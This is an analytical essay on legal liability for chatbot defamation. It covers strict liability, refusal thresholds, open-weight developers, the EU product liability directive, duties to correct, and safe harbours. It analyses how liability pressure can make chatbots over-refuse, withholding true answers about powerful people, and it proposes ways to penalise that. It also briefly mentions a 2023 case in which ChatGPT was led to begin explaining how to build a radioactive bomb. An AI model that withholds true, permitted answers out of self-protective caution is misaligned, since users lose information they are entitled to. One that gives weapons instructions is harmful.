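Users can't sue over a true answer they never received. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for online platforms: strict liability makes them work harder to remove illegal content, but also gives them a reason to remove lawful content to be safe.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about politicians that the chatbot could answer with 70% confidence. If it stays silent, it prevents 300 false answers but also withholds 700 true ones. With the values used above, society loses 4,300 units, while the developer avoids losing 2,000.

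Competition reduces the problem, because users who get too many refusals may switch to another chatbot. But this only works when users notice that something is missing. A short biography of a minister that leaves out a corruption conviction looks complete, so the developer may lose no customers over it.

### Who gets a careful answer

The developer's expected costs depend on whom an answer is about. Suppose a false accusation does 9 units of harm to anyone, but a senator always makes the developer pay for it, while someone like Keller does so once in 100 times. The developer's threshold for repeating an accusation is then 90% for the senator and 8% for Keller. A chatbot that followed these incentives would withhold an accusation against the senator that was 80% likely to be true and repeat one against Keller that was 10% likely to be true.

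In American defamation law, the actual malice rule makes it harder for public figures to win. But powerful people can put pressure on companies without winning in court. Google removed Gemma within hours of Blackburn's letter, and Starbuck got an advisory role at Meta as part of a settlement. Both had good reason to complain about what the chatbots had said, and it is fair for a company to respond. The danger is that the company fixes the problem for people who can cause it trouble and leaves the model just as likely to invent crimes for everyone else.

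A developer is less likely to do this if it has to fix a general error rate, as under the DSA, than if it responds to lawsuits one by one. If a single check applies to all accusations, a senator's threat of legal action may even help Keller.

### Small and open-weight developers

A lawsuit that costs $1 million to defend adds $1 to the cost of each answer for a developer whose chatbot gives a million answers a year, but only a hundredth of a cent for a developer whose chatbot gives ten billion. Large companies probably attract more lawsuits, but a single lawsuit could close a small company.

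Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, worries more about new legislation than about lawsuits. He argues that rules written for a specific technology tend to entrench large companies, which have the most influence over the wording, and that they become outdated because agencies find them hard to revise. He would mostly leave AI to general law, which judges can adapt case by case. His warning is persuasive for detailed technical requirements, but general law burdens small developers too. German courts still disagree about who is responsible for an AI summary, and a small company is less able than Google to pay for years of appeals.

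The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't add Keller's name to a filter on someone else's computer or replace every copy. If the developer had to pay for what all those copies wrote, its legal exposure would grow with use it couldn't control, and it might stop releasing models. But Keller would have no remedy if nobody had to pay.

Liability should be divided according to who controls the chatbot's answers. A company that runs a chatbot for the public can filter its answers and respond to complaints, so it should be liable for them. The original developer should be liable at most for faults it could reasonably have found before release. This would still burden a small company that runs someone else's model, but the company could at least do something about the output.

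### Harms that damage nobody's reputation

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* recounts how, in 2023, Matt Korda got ChatGPT to begin explaining how to build a radioactive bomb, an answer that defamed no one. If a company's lawyers mostly see complaints about false statements, they may ask engineers to do more work on preventing false accusations, which leaves less time to test whether the model helps people build weapons.

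Other laws could fill part of this gap. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, he now wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes.

However, liability is a poor tool for preventing the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $500 billion, its owners would bear at most 5% of the cost. They would therefore have too little reason to prevent it, even if they expected courts to hold them responsible. Preventing such harms requires rules that apply before release, such as mandatory testing.

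Most of what defamation law covers falls outside the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover some harms that defamation law does not. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

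Article 6 of the directive allows compensation for only three types of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Damage to reputation is not on the list. Under the recitals, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't by themselves trigger liability. Keller therefore couldn't use the directive to claim for the job she lost. Companies couldn't use it at all, because it compensates only natural persons.

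Keller may still have one route under the directive, which counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury and covers the financial losses that result from it. If the false accusation made her clinically depressed, she could try to claim for her treatment and for the income she lost through illness. The developer would reply that the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so a false sentence can't be a defective product. She would answer that the defect is in the software that produced the sentence. No court has had the chance to decide between these arguments.

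If she got that far, a disclaimer would help the developer less than OpenAI's warnings helped it against Walters. According to the directive's recitals, warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. The directive leaves national defamation law unchanged, so it should mainly give developers more reason to worry about physical and psychological injury. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects some open-weight developers but not a company that releases a model as part of its business.

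### A duty to correct after notice

A duty to correct keeps *L* low until a victim complains, then raises it sharply for the specific claim in the complaint. This fits Bar-Gill and Hamdani's reasoning, because Keller's certificate lets the developer confirm at almost no cost that the claim is false. It also removes some of the incentive to stay ignorant, since the developer can't avoid learning of a problem once someone has complained in writing.

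The remedy should include a correction as well as money, because ChatGPT could still repeat a libel after the victim has won damages, as *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) points out. A useful duty would require the developer to test a fix with several differently worded prompts and show the victim the results.

The duty would not have helped Keller with the first employer, who rejected her before she knew about the accusation. People can also abuse it. With *b* at 1 and *L* at 9 after a complaint, the developer will keep a claim only if it is more than 90% sure that the claim is true. A minister with a real conviction then needs to create only a little more than 10% doubt to have the claim removed. The law could require proof, such as a court record, and make the developer publish a list of the claims about public officials that it has suppressed. It would have to treat private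 people differently, because a public list of false accusations against them would spread the accusations further.

### Protection for careful developers

A safe harbour would exempt a developer from liability if it took specified precautions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes one for developers that join a private oversight scheme. The main version of the proposal covers only tort claims over users' misuse of a model, so it would not apply when an employer asks an ordinary question about Keller. The paper also discusses a rebuttable presumption in the developer's favour, possibly for all tort claims. Keller could still win under that rule by proving that the developer had not been careful.

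In the simple model, a complete safe harbour sets *L* to zero once the developer has taken the required steps. The developer then has the same incentive as one with a perfect disclaimer, and gains from every guess that those steps don't prevent. The protection should therefore depend on results as well as procedures. A developer might have to show, in independent tests, that its chatbot rarely invents convictions or withholds real ones.

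The rebuttable presumption seems better, because developers that ignore a problem outside the tests could still be held liable. But Keller would need access to the company's records to rebut it. The EU's product liability directive offers a useful model. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely.

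*Large Language Models as Search Engines* predicts that, even without a new law, companies that follow the code of practice under the EU's AI Act will probably expect reduced liability. That would be reasonable if the code dealt with false accusations in detail, but carefully assessing the risk of cyberattacks does not protect Keller from a false accusation. Spier and Van Loo (2025) question the economic reasons for shielding online platforms from liability when others use them to cause harm. Their doubts apply more strongly to a chatbot that makes up the accusation itself.

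### A cost for wrongful refusal

Under this model, making refusals costly to the developer could compensate victims fully without encouraging silence. If each refusal costs the developer *r*, its threshold becomes (*L* − *r*)/(*L* + *b*). With *L* at 9 and *b* at 1, a refusal cost of about 4.3 lowers the threshold from 90% to society's 47%. Cutting *L* to 0.9 would lower the threshold just as far, but Keller would recover only a tenth of her loss.

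A regulator could not sensibly fine a company for each refusal, because the right fine would depend on the value of a true answer. That value differs between a question about a minister and one about a bookkeeper, and a refusal to help with a weapon should carry no fine at all. In the United States, a law that forced chatbots to answer might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat their output as the developer's speech.

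A more realistic approach would be to require developers to publish how often their chatbots invent criminal convictions and how often they withhold real ones, similar to China's two-sided tests. If the results influenced customers or earned developers legal protection, a developer whose chatbot withheld real convictions would be at a disadvantage, provided that testers counted evasive replies as refusals.
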